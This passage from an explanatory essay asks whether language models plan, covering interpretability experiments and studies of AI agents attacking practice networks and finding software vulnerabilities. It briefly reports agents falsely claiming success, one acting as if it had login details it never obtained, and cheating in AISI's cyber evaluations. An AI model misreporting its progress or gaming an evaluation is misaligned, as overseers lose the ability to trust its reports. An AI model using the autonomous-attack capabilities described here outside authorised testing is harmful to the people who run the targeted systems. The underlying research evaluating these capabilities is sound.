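The experiments on code come closer to that situation, because an early character can determine what a program can do. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B solved correctly. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. The program has to specify position 1 (programmers count from 0), and it needs a comma just before the sorting instruction that contains this number. When the model was about to write the comma, features for the later "1" were already active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

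Another task was to compute the *n*-th tetrahedral number, which is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature for the "2", the model abandoned the formula at its first bracket and wrote an incorrect rule for computing each number from the one before. The researchers selected these cases because they show planning. At other points, even in similar tasks, the same model improvised. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, still solved the tasks where the later model improvised, but did worse on those that involved planning.

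So a single model may plan in some tasks but not in others. Hanna and Ameisen found something similar when they asked Qwen-3 models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on a word the model hasn't written yet. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" when the coming word required it, and suppressing its features for "accountant" made it less likely to do so. But the same model did little planning when it wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen think models acquire planning piecemeal, for common tasks where it improves their predictions.

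### Boards, streets and orbits

Devising a plan also requires some representation of what each step would change. The classic experiments on this used Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a model trained on the game represents the state of the board internally. According to Ma and Rui's summary, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that simple probes can read this representation and that researchers can manipulate it. These studies passed the stricter test, and many people took them as evidence that predicting the next item in a sequence can teach a model about the world that produced it.

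Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, warned that a model can make legal moves in a game without representing much about it. They imagined a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, using no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when its column is full.

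They therefore used longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same place, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different places, it should allow some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. In the company's network, for example, an intruder who is inside A with K has the same options however she got there.

Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, whose map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The models chose a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route, but they did badly on the longer tests and coped poorly with detours. The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by the models' routes and found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true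 street map".

They had drawn this conclusion from the models' outputs. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the most accurate taxi model, which had learned from random routes, and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the model's activity, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. They then changed the model's internal representation of the taxi's position to an intersection next to the destination, to see whether the model would make the turn that led there. It did so in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. The model also had an internal signal for the direction of the destination. Without this signal, it still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

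The model got lost because it confused one place with another. Its map represents more than 4,500 intersections using lists of 1,600 numbers, so their representations overlap. On unusual routes, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens and the signal for another intersection can dominate. The model may then choose a turn that exists at that intersection but not where the taxi is. When Beckmann and colleagues forced the taxi off course, 25.6% of rides included an illegal turn. In a test without forced detours, removing the interference reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Most confusions did not lead to illegal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations.

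This reverses Vafa and colleagues' explanation of that model, but their practical warning still holds because the model remains unreliable off its usual routes. A language model could fail on the company's network for a similar reason. It might correctly represent that D accepts K only from A but lose track of whether the intruder is in A or W. The mistake would look like a failure to learn the rule, though a clearer record of the intruder's position might be enough to correct it.

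In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa's group found a different kind of failure in a model that had learned to predict planets' orbits accurately. They trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on the planet at each point, to see whether it would easily pick up Newton's law, but the forces it produced followed a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why this happened and compares the model to Kepler, who described the shape of the orbits, rather than Newton, who explained them.

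The orbit result shows that a model can predict accurately without knowing the underlying rules. An attack planner like this would fail on networks with unusual rules, as would a model that recombines old plans. But the taxi case is a reason not to conclude from a model's answers alone that it contains no knowledge of the rules.

### From a rhyme to a network

A rhyme is a much smaller goal than a hack. The model needs one suitable word, about eight tokens ahead in Ma and Rui's couplets, and it has many to choose from. Attack plans can have dozens of steps, some of which depend on earlier ones, and a wrong step may end the attempt. The taxi and Othello models are closer to the hacking case in that they have to track a changing state, but each learned a single fixed world from a very large number of examples. A language model reading about the company's network has to build its representation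 from one description, which a real intruder wouldn't have.

A simple experiment by Lindsey and colleagues may be the most relevant to a chain of steps. They asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before Claude answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced these with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The model had derived an intermediate fact and used it in the next step, as a planner has to do when it records that the intruder is now inside A. The model also had a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so it used both recall and reasoning.

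Memory and computation also mix in arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimated the rough size of the answer, separately found its last digit from a memorised table of one-digit sums, and then combined the two. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. If a model produces attack plans in a similar way, the same step would draw on both remembered pieces and real computation, and the difference between recombining and devising would depend on how much each contributes.

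None of these experiments gave a model a security task, but the methods would carry over. A researcher could take the earlier pair of networks that differ only in whether D accepts K from W. She would find where the model's activity differs between the two, copy that activity from one run to the other, and see whether the plan switches between the direct route and the one through A. If the plan switched, and the result held for networks with other rules and wording, the model would be using the rule to choose its steps. To show that it looks ahead, she would need a network where the rule affects the first step.

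The essay on the arithmetic model proposes a similar test for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Researchers would check whether the agents had an internal representation of the limits of their task, whether its strength predicted which agents would stop, and whether changing it would change what the agents did. The test requires access to the model's activations, so METR couldn't have run it on the deactivated main model.

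## How the plans fare when carried out on test networks

In the example of the company's network, the tester and the model both start with the information that D refuses the key from W. An intruder wouldn't know this. She might not learn that machine A exists until she got into W and looked around. Planning researchers call such a problem partially observable, because she can discover the facts about the network only by acting, a few at a time. The puzzles described earlier supply all their rules, but a plan for attacking a real network rests partly on guesses, so two plans can look equally good until someone carries them out.

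A sound plan may include a step that fails. Suppose the intruder holds the key K and knows that D accepts it from A, but doesn't know whether D also accepts it from W. Going through A takes two steps. Trying D directly from W takes one step if D accepts the key and three if it refuses, since she then has to go through A. If *p* is the probability that D accepts, the direct attempt takes *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p* steps on average, which is less than two whenever *p* is above one half. If a refusal would set off an alarm, she should require a higher probability before trying D directly.

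So a refusal at D doesn't mean that she planned badly. Her next move is better evidence of how well she plans. She should note that D refuses K from W, discard any plan that needs D to accept it, and keep everything else she has learned. An agent that has to replan like this can fail by choosing steps that could never lead to D, forgetting what it has found, or treating a guess as a fact. It can also pick the right step but get the command wrong, which is only weak evidence about its planning. A final score doesn't distinguish between these failures, so several research groups have tried to separate them.

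### Leaving the commands to other software

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*, built ten practice networks of 25 to 50 machines. On most, the attacker's goal was to copy data from every database. The largest network imitates the one in the Equifax breach. It has 48 databases to reach and 246 distinct states an attacker can pass through.

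In the first tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote their own commands, with five attempts per network. No model fully succeeded on any network. Sonnet had the best result, getting 11 of the 25 files on one network. An older system, in which a person types in whatever commands the model suggests without adding any advice, was also tested and reached no goal on any network.

To find out why, they drew a graph of each network's states and compared the models' commands with it. Many commands couldn't lead to any useful state on that network. Others were aimed at a useful state but contained an error, such as a wrong setting, which caused further failures.

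The proposed remedy, a system called Incalmo, separates deciding what to do from working out how to do it. The model picks from a short list of general actions, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and specialised software carries out each action and returns the result. With Incalmo, the same three models reached at least some of their goals on nine of the ten networks. Even small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 reached every goal on five networks, whereas the larger models without Incalmo had not reached all the goals on any network.

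This suggests that the models could already choose sensible sequences of actions, and that their trouble with commands had hidden this ability. But Incalmo also makes choosing easier, because its short list of suitable actions leaves out most of the irrelevant commands on which the models had wasted effort. Whoever wrote the list therefore did part of the planning.

Some of the networks also repeat one pattern. In two of them, all 25 machines have a weakness and hold data worth copying. An agent with a fixed routine (scan, enter whatever it can, copy what it finds) might do well there without comparing any plans. Singer and colleagues used only publicly known flaws, so their networks don't test whether models can find new ones.

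### Giving agents an expert's plan

*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, May 2026) separates planning from execution the other way round. Its agents had to issue their own commands, but some received a ready-made plan written by an expert. The researchers, working on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, used an isolated imitation of an office network. An agent started with access to one machine and had to read a protected file on another. The expert's plan had nine tasks in the simpler scenario and ten in the harder one, which involved moving through more machines.

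An agent given the expert's plan received the tasks in order, each with a test for success. An agent that made its own plan broke the objective into tasks itself. In a fully autonomous run, the agent received only the objective and had to map the network before it could plan. A second copy of the same model judged whether each task was complete, and the researchers checked these judgments by hand for the runs with the expert's plan.

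| Model and scenario | Expert's plan | Self-made plan | Fully autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, simpler | 9 of 9 tasks | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, simpler | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1, simpler | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, simpler | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, harder | 6 of 10 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harder | 6 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
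| GPT-5.1, harder | 5 of 10 | 2 of 15 | 3 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, harder | 4 of 10 | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

A fifth model, DeepSeek V3.2, completed one of the expert's nine tasks and two of its own ten in the simpler scenario.

These figures come from each model's best run, so typical runs did worse. The columns are also hard to compare, because an agent that writes its own plan decides how many tasks there are. In the simpler scenario, Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of the 20 tasks it had set itself, but one of the four it missed was getting access to the target. Opus 4.5 completed 19 of its 20. It failed to obtain an administrator's login details, but found another way to the file and read it.

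The Opus run is a clear case of replanning. The agent's own plan included getting the login details, and when every attempt failed, it kept the goal and switched to another way of reaching it. In another run, by contrast, Sonnet 4.5 searched for login details for 29 minutes without finding any, and the judge marked the task as incomplete, but the agent carried on as if it had them. It reused an earlier password, the next machine rejected it, and the run ended short of the goal.

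Sonnet made the same kind of mistake that appears in the direct plan. In most accounts of a break-in, the attacker finds login details and then uses them, so using them looked like the natural next step even though its precondition was not met. Mamun and colleagues saw this in several runs by both Claude models. The recombination view would predict this kind of mistake.

They conclude that the main difficulty is often executing and verifying dependent steps, rather than forming an abstract plan. In the harder scenario, no model completed more than six of the ten tasks even with the expert's plan, which supports this conclusion. The logs also support it, since in one run the agent needed four attempts at the opening task, mostly because of badly formed commands.

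But this doesn't show that the agents' own plans were as good as the expert's. The expert's plan included knowledge of the network and a test for each step, so an agent that received it had less to discover and keep track of. The comparison measures the combined value of everything in the expert's plan.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

Another way to separate planning from execution is to study the logs of failed attacks. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failed runs by five systems. If an agent described the right approach but lacked a tool or got the command wrong, they attributed the failure to a gap in its capabilities. If it had used its tools successfully earlier in the run and then went wrong, they attributed the failure to poor planning or poor tracking of the attack's state.

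| What went wrong | Share of failed runs |
| --- | --- |
| Missing tool or badly formed command | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgot something it had found | 18% |
| Committed too early to one route | 16% |
| Explored too much or too little before attacking | 12% |
| Completed separate stages but failed to connect them | 12% |

Overall, 42% of the failures were gaps in capability and 58% were failures of planning or tracking, but the split depends on the length of the attack. On web challenges that take one to three steps, better tools resolved 68% of the failures. On a practice network where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of the failures persisted regardless of the agent's tools.

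Agents can forget what they have found and so lose track of the attack. As an agent works, its record grows and fills more of the model's context window, which is the text the model can take in at once. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. An agent may therefore find a key and understand what it is for, but fail to use it an hour later. The taxi model in the previous section got lost for a similar reason, since it had a good map but sometimes lost track of where it was on it.

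Deng and colleagues attribute the planning failures to the agents' inability to tell whether a route needed three more steps or thirty. As a result, the agents persisted with hopeless routes and abandoned good ones. The researchers built a system that has the model estimate the remaining distance along each route and combines this estimate with other signs of difficulty, such as how often the route has failed. The system also stores discovered facts outside the conversation. Adding the difficulty estimates cut the rate of planning and tracking failures from 58% to 27% and left the other failures unchanged. On a practice network of five machines, the complete system gained control of four, while earlier systems gained control of at most two.

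In a pilot with GPT-4o on 50 runs, the estimates were wrong by 4.2 steps on average, a large error when a whole attack may take fewer than ten. But they ranked the routes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 between estimated and actual order, where 1 would be perfect. So the model had some information about what lay ahead that the older agents had not used systematically. This needn't mean that it simulated each route, because a model trained on many reports could rank routes by how long similar attacks usually take.

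*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, April 2026) made a broader comparison of 15 systems on one set of web challenges, usually with the same DeepSeek model inside. More than 15 researchers spent four months reading over 1,500 logs. When an agent had to combine several flaws, only 16.67% of attempts completed the chain. In about 57% of attempts in another test, the agent identified the right known vulnerability but failed to turn it into a working attack. Each percentage appears to come from a single challenge, so neither should be treated as a general rate.

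The second result could mean that the agents recalled the vulnerability's name without working out how it applied to the target. A simpler explanation is that they lacked some technical detail, which is plausible because libraries of tested examples did help with known vulnerabilities.

Another experiment by Peng and colleagues bears more directly on recombination. Six of the systems could look things up in a library of hacking knowledge, and three of the six did clearly better when the researchers removed the libraries. One system's score rose from 42 to 57 and another's from 83 to 90. In the logs, the retrieved text often didn't match the target and sent the agent after the wrong idea. The agents had treated instructions for attacking a different target as information about their own.

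Eight of the 13 purpose-built systems also falsely reported success at least once, usually because they mistook another string for the flag. Using stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, didn't eliminate these errors. In such cases, the agent stopped because it wrongly concluded that it had reached the goal, though its plan may have been fine until then.

### Adding a conventional planner

If agents lose track of what they have established, a conventional planner could keep track of it for them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this with a system called CheckMate in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*.

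They had first tested existing agents on 120 practice targets, disguised so that the agents wouldn't recognise them. The best was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet 4.5, but it rarely kept to a plan. It might find a promising attack, download what it needed, then drop the idea and start on something unrelated. It sometimes skipped the investigation and went straight to an attack it remembered. In Bratman's terms, the agent had hardly adopted these plans, because they did little to settle what it would do next.

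A conventional planner has to know in advance what each action will achieve, which is impossible when the action is a scan. CheckMate therefore leaves some effects blank until the action has run. It works in a loop:

1. The planner compares each action's preconditions with the facts established so far and lists the actions that can run.
2. A language model picks one of them, and an agent carries it out.
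3. Another program, often a language model, translates the result into facts, which the planner adds to its record.
4. If the goal is now within reach, the planner supplies the remaining steps. Otherwise the loop starts again.

If nobody knew whether D accepts K from W on the company's network, trying the key could be an action with its effect left blank. The refusal would then be recorded as a fact.

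CheckMate gained working access to the target in 88% of its attempts, and the researchers report success rates more than 20% higher than Claude Code's. On 20 tasks that both could complete, CheckMate averaged 7.75 minutes and 68 cents per task, less than half of Claude Code's time and cost. CheckMate was also more consistent. On about a quarter of the tasks, Claude Code succeeded at least once but not in all three attempts.

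An agent that already planned reliably would gain little from a planner, so these results are evidence that Sonnet 4.5 did not plan reliably, at least as Claude Code used it. They don't show how unreliable its planning was, because CheckMate also came with ready-made actions for specialised tools that Claude Code tended to neglect, and some of the improvement must be due to them. Most targets had only one vulnerable application, so they seldom required a long plan.

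The language model was still important to the planning, because the planner can list the possible actions but can't rank them by how promising they are. The planner's guarantees are also weaker here than in a puzzle. When CheckMate runs out of actions, it reports that the target can't be broken into, but this holds only for the actions in its library, and only if the language model has translated every result correctly.

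### A 32-step attack

The agents in these studies mostly ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models have since completed much longer attacks on an isolated practice network, or cyber range, that AISI calls "The Last Ones". It imitates a company's network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to gaining full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. According to The Decoder, the network has about 20 machines in four separate parts. The agent starts with no login details, so it has to find them during the attack and remember where they work.

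AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

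OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported a score of 2 out of 10 in early May, and AISI reported 3 out of 10 later that month.

Deng and colleagues wrote in February that fully autonomous penetration testing remained distant and that better models alone wouldn't remove the planning failures. They may still be right about difficult, well-defended targets. But an agent that forgot its discoveries as often as the agents in their sample did would be very unlikely to complete 32 dependent steps.

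The test networks are small and have no active defenders or defensive tools. The agent starts with access to the network and isn't penalized for setting off alerts. For these reasons, AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The missing penalty is especially relevant to planning, because an agent that can try every attack without penalty has less need to work out which one will succeed.

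The agents could also use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, about 80 times what the longest run in Mamun's study used, and scores were still rising at that limit. Some completed steps may not have involved the intended attack, since the cheating mentioned earlier occurred in all of AISI's cyber evaluations. AISI has since built a hardened range, and Help Net Security reports that models got through that one too.

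### How reliable each step has to be

Finishing 3 attempts in 10 is more impressive given that each attempt requires 32 steps. If every step has the same probability *p* of success, the steps are independent, and the agent gets only one try at each, it finishes with probability *p*³².

- To finish 3 times in 10, it needs *p* = 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3% per step.
- To finish 6 times in 10, it needs *p* = 0.6^(1/32), or about 98.4% per step.

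On these assumptions, the newer version of Mythos Preview failed at fewer than half as many steps as the older one. But each version made only ten attempts, so the improvement could be partly luck. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for a score of 3 in 10, and from 26% to 88% for 6 in 10.

AISI's other figures suggest that some steps were harder than others. If every step had the same chance of success and a failure ended the attempt, Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 steps, would finish about 46% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, would finish about 22%. Mythos Preview finished 30% and Opus 4.6 finished none. With so few attempts, these differences could be chance, but we would also see them if a few difficult steps stopped most of the runs.

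Results from AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", support the same conclusion. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, or about 84% success per step. The earlier version didn't finish it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so this doesn't show how well it could attack industrial equipment.

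The assumption of a single try is even less realistic. An agent sees the result of each command and can try again. If each try had a 50% chance of success and the agent had six tries at every step, it would get through a step with probability 1 − (1/2)⁶, which is also about 98.4%. It would then finish the 32-step attack 60% of the time. An agent could therefore get the same score by almost never making a mistake or by making mistakes often and recovering from nearly all of them.

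That calculation assumes each new try has an independent chance of success, which is true only if the agent changes something that matters. In Mamun's study, some agents got stuck repeating attempts that differed only superficially and failed in the same way. Sonnet 4.5 once tried 15 times to get an administrator's login details and never succeeded. If each try had an independent chance of one half, 15 failures in a row would happen about once in 33,000 cases. The tries were failing for a common reason, so more tries like them would not have helped.

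To recover from such a failure, an agent has to find out which of its assumptions was wrong and choose a route that doesn't depend on it. This is very close to devising a plan, but harder, because the agent has to discover the rules as it goes. An agent that regularly recovers over 32 steps is therefore better evidence of planning than one that gets everything right on a familiar network, where it may only be following a recipe.

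A sceptic can still reply that the agent found the right recipe by trial and error rather than by planning, trying remembered recipes until one worked. This could often work on a test network without alarms if the agent remembered enough recipes.

Ending each run after a set number of alerts would help test this explanation. An agent that could identify its bad ideas only by trying them would do much worse under such a limit. An agent that saw D refuse K from W, and then skipped every other route that depended on the same connection, would do almost as well as without it.

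## Whether models find weaknesses nobody had described

A model that gets through a practice network may be repeating attacks it has read about. It can't do that with a security flaw that nobody had described when its developers collected the training data. But a new flaw can closely resemble known ones, so a model that finds one may still be recombining what it has read.

### New flaws and new kinds of flaw

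Suppose machine W on the company's network runs a program that the company wrote itself. Nobody has reported a flaw in it, but its programmer may have made a common mistake, such as trusting whatever a visitor types into a form. That flaw would be new, but of a familiar kind. For the kind itself to be new, the mistake would have to be one that nobody had yet recognised as dangerous in any program.

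In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction between a class of flaw and an instance of it. Their example is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests for him. Researchers have known about this class since at least 2011, but a 2021 attack on Microsoft, which Zhu and colleagues count among the biggest hacks of all time, used a new instance of it.

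Recombination can explain part of how a model finds a new flaw of a familiar kind. A model that has read about thousands of such mistakes can sometimes guess correctly that W's program contains one. But recombination can't explain how the model tells which programs contain the mistake, because that depends on the code in front of it. If a model suggested the same twenty mistakes for every program and somebody else tested them, recombination would explain all of the model's part. But if most of its reports about unfamiliar programs are correct, something must have checked them. Even the first guess would be hard to explain for a new kind of flaw, since the model would have no pattern to follow.

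Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if the people who could fix it don't know about it. The argument about recall depends instead on whether the training data described the flaw. A flaw that became public last week is no longer a zero-day, but a model whose training ended last year can't have learned about it in training.

### GPT-4 with and without descriptions

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), an early study, seemed to show that GPT-4 could attack real software but could rarely find the weaknesses itself. Fang, Bindu and colleagues rebuilt, in isolation, software with 15 publicly known flaws, mostly in web applications. They gave GPT-4 tools for browsing, running commands and searching the web. With the published description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 in at least one of five attempts, and 40% of its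 attempts succeeded. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none even with the descriptions.

Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023. GPT-4 exploited nine of them, so it can't have remembered those attacks from training. But the agent could search the web, and Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found working exploits online for 11 of the flaws. Most were a few lines long, and the official US vulnerability database linked to them. When he gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without web access, it failed because the description left out a detail that the published exploits contained.

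Rohlf didn't show that the agent had copied those exploits, and he couldn't check, because Fang and colleagues withheld their code and, at OpenAI's request, their prompts. But his explanation fits the drop from 13 to one, since a description that names the flaw also tells the agent what to search for.

Without descriptions of the flaws, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. It also tended to pick one type of attack and keep trying variations of it. Fang and colleagues report that it identified 55.6% of the flaws published after its training. There were 11 such flaws, and no whole number out of 11 gives that percentage. Five out of nine does, so they may have left two flaws out of the calculation.

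Zhu and colleagues, from the same research group, addressed the problem of web searches in their follow-up. They used 14 web flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended, gave the agents no descriptions of them, and made sure the agents didn't look them up. One agent explored the site and chose what to attempt, a second assigned the work, and specialist agents each tried one class of attack. The team of agents exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts, about twice as many as a single GPT-4 agent. Only 18% of individual attempts succeeded.

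The model had not seen these flaws before, but they had already been published, and recombination can explain much of the result. The researchers gave each specialist five or six documents about its class of flaw, and the success rate per attempt fell by about half when they removed the documents. One specialist, given general instructions to look for one class of flaw on a website, gave up on its first run, exploited a flaw other than the published one on its second, and exploited the published one on its third. Another specialist tried a different class three times and failed each time. Trying familiar attacks on every page until one works could produce these results. The 2024 results are still a useful baseline, because later models have done much better in tests whose results are harder to explain this way.

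### Keeping the answers out of the test

A test is contaminated if the model's training data include its answers, and public hacking tests are especially likely to be contaminated because people publish solutions. A chart in Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows the best score on Cybench, a widely used public test, rising from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. The chart's compilers had lowered some older models' scores because of contamination.

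Irregular therefore also uses private tasks, which experts design to avoid any overlap with public ones. On the hardest of these, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that year. The tasks include chaining several flaws and working out undocumented protocols. Irregular attributes part of the rise to better tools and software around the models. Because the tasks are secret, models are unlikely to have recalled the solutions, but outsiders have to trust Irregular's judgment of how new the tasks are.

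Another safeguard is to use only flaws that became public after training. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 real attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. All 12 were reported after the training data of every tested model had ended. In a local simulation, a model had to find the flaw in each contract and use it to steal the money. With eight attempts at each, Claude Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on all 12.

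Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes the model, but they have published the test so that others can run it. Twelve contracts is a small sample. Every contract also contains a flaw that someone has already exploited, which makes the task easier in one respect than auditing ordinary code, where there may be nothing to find.

### Searching software for unknown flaws

Recall is the least plausible explanation when nobody is known to have found the flaw before. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for testing the model on zero-days in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. When they asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known weaknesses in Linux instead, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs.

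For the new search, the Anthropic team put each open-source program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet access. The procedure was fairly simple:

1. Claude rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw.
2. Separate agents took different files, starting with the most promising, and read the code for possible mistakes.
3. Each agent ran the program to test its suspicions, then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with a demonstration.
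4. Another copy of the model judged whether the flaw was real and important.

People chose the programs, built the procedure and wrote a short request to find a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues say the model found almost all the flaws without further human help, though the agents did have help from other software. The team concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data where it shouldn't, partly because an existing tool detects them very reliably. An agent could also run the program to find out if its idea was wrong.

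A sceptic can therefore say that the model supplies familiar guesses and a crash detector reliably rejects the bad ones. Kambhampati explains impressive demonstrations in much the same way, except that in his account a person rejects the bad ideas.

One difficulty for this explanation is that software for generating and testing guesses already existed. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes. Researchers had fuzzed FFmpeg, a video-processing program, so heavily that Carlini and colleagues call it one of the most thoroughly tested projects in the world. Mythos Preview still found a 16-year-old flaw in it that depends on a very unusual video file. It also found several other important flaws in a few hundred runs, far fewer tries than a fuzzer gets, at a cost of about $10,000. The model's advantage presumably came from reading the code, which let it work out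 which unusual inputs were worth trying.

A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD is even better evidence. It depends on two mistakes. The first is usually harmless. The second matters only under a condition that looks impossible, but the first makes that condition possible. This sort of interaction distinguishes a plan from a list of plausible steps, and it would be hard to find by checking for one familiar mistake at a time. But Carlini and colleagues explain the flaw in their own words and don't show the model's reasoning, so readers can't tell how the model connected the two mistakes.

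The researchers ran the search on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and it produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Some of the selection therefore came from the researchers repeating the search.

### How many findings were real, and how many were new

Anthropic has since used several Claude models to search open-source software. Its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026), gives these totals for 2 November 2026.

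| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed after Anthropic's report | 629 |

The firms judged 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed (94.2%) to be real. This rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because Anthropic prioritises the findings that look most serious. The number reported to maintainers also includes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent without an outside review. Still, a system that guessed familiar mistakes without checking them would be very unlikely to be right about so many of the reviewed findings.

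A flaw can be real without being new. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the firms' count of real flaws includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. In November Anthropic lowered its count of flaws reported to maintainers after discovering that many of the reports duplicated its other findings.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its own records about five months into Glasswing. He found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's dashboard also listed 421 fixed flaws, while its detailed ledger showed only 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. He still considers AI tools very valuable for finding them. An earlier VulnCheck post mentions a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that another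 group had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

These duplicates reduce the number of discoveries that Anthropic can claim, but they are weaker evidence of recall. A maintainer may have fixed a flaw after the model found it, while the finding waited for review. Anyone who attributes the result to recall would have to show that the training data already described the flaw. The 629 fixed flaws are the safest figure for novelty, because Anthropic counts only patches that arrived after its report. Even if a fair number of these are recording errors, hundreds would remain.

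Results also vary between projects. Anthropic says in a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Garrity reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received five findings, of which only one was a vulnerability. Three were false and one was an ordinary bug.

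Claude and the maintainers also disagreed about how serious the flaws were. Where the records contained both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Contractors who reviewed 198 earlier reports for Anthropic agreed with Claude's exact rating 89% of the time. A less serious flaw is less useful to an intruder, but the model still had to find it.

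In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier criticises the company for withholding details, which leaves readers to take too much on trust. He also rejects the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. The missing details are a good reason to rely on fixed flaws, which people outside Anthropic can inspect. If he is right that Mythos Preview is no better than other models, the ability to find new flaws is more widespread among language models than Anthropic's claim suggests.

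Most of the published flaws are of familiar kinds. Of the 95 numbered vulnerabilities on the dashboard's public list, 45 involve a program writing outside the memory set aside for it, and another 15 involve a program using memory it has already released. One, in the social networking software Mastodon, belongs to the same class as the 2021 attack on Microsoft. These categories are broad, so a clever new variation could still fall within one of them. But Carlini and colleagues say that the techniques Mythos Preview used were well understood, and that the novelty lay in the particular flaws and in how the model combined the techniques.

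### Turning a flaw into an attack

A flaw is only a fact about the target, so finding one isn't yet planning an attack. An exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw, is much closer to a plan, because each step changes the state of the program and later steps depend on those changes.

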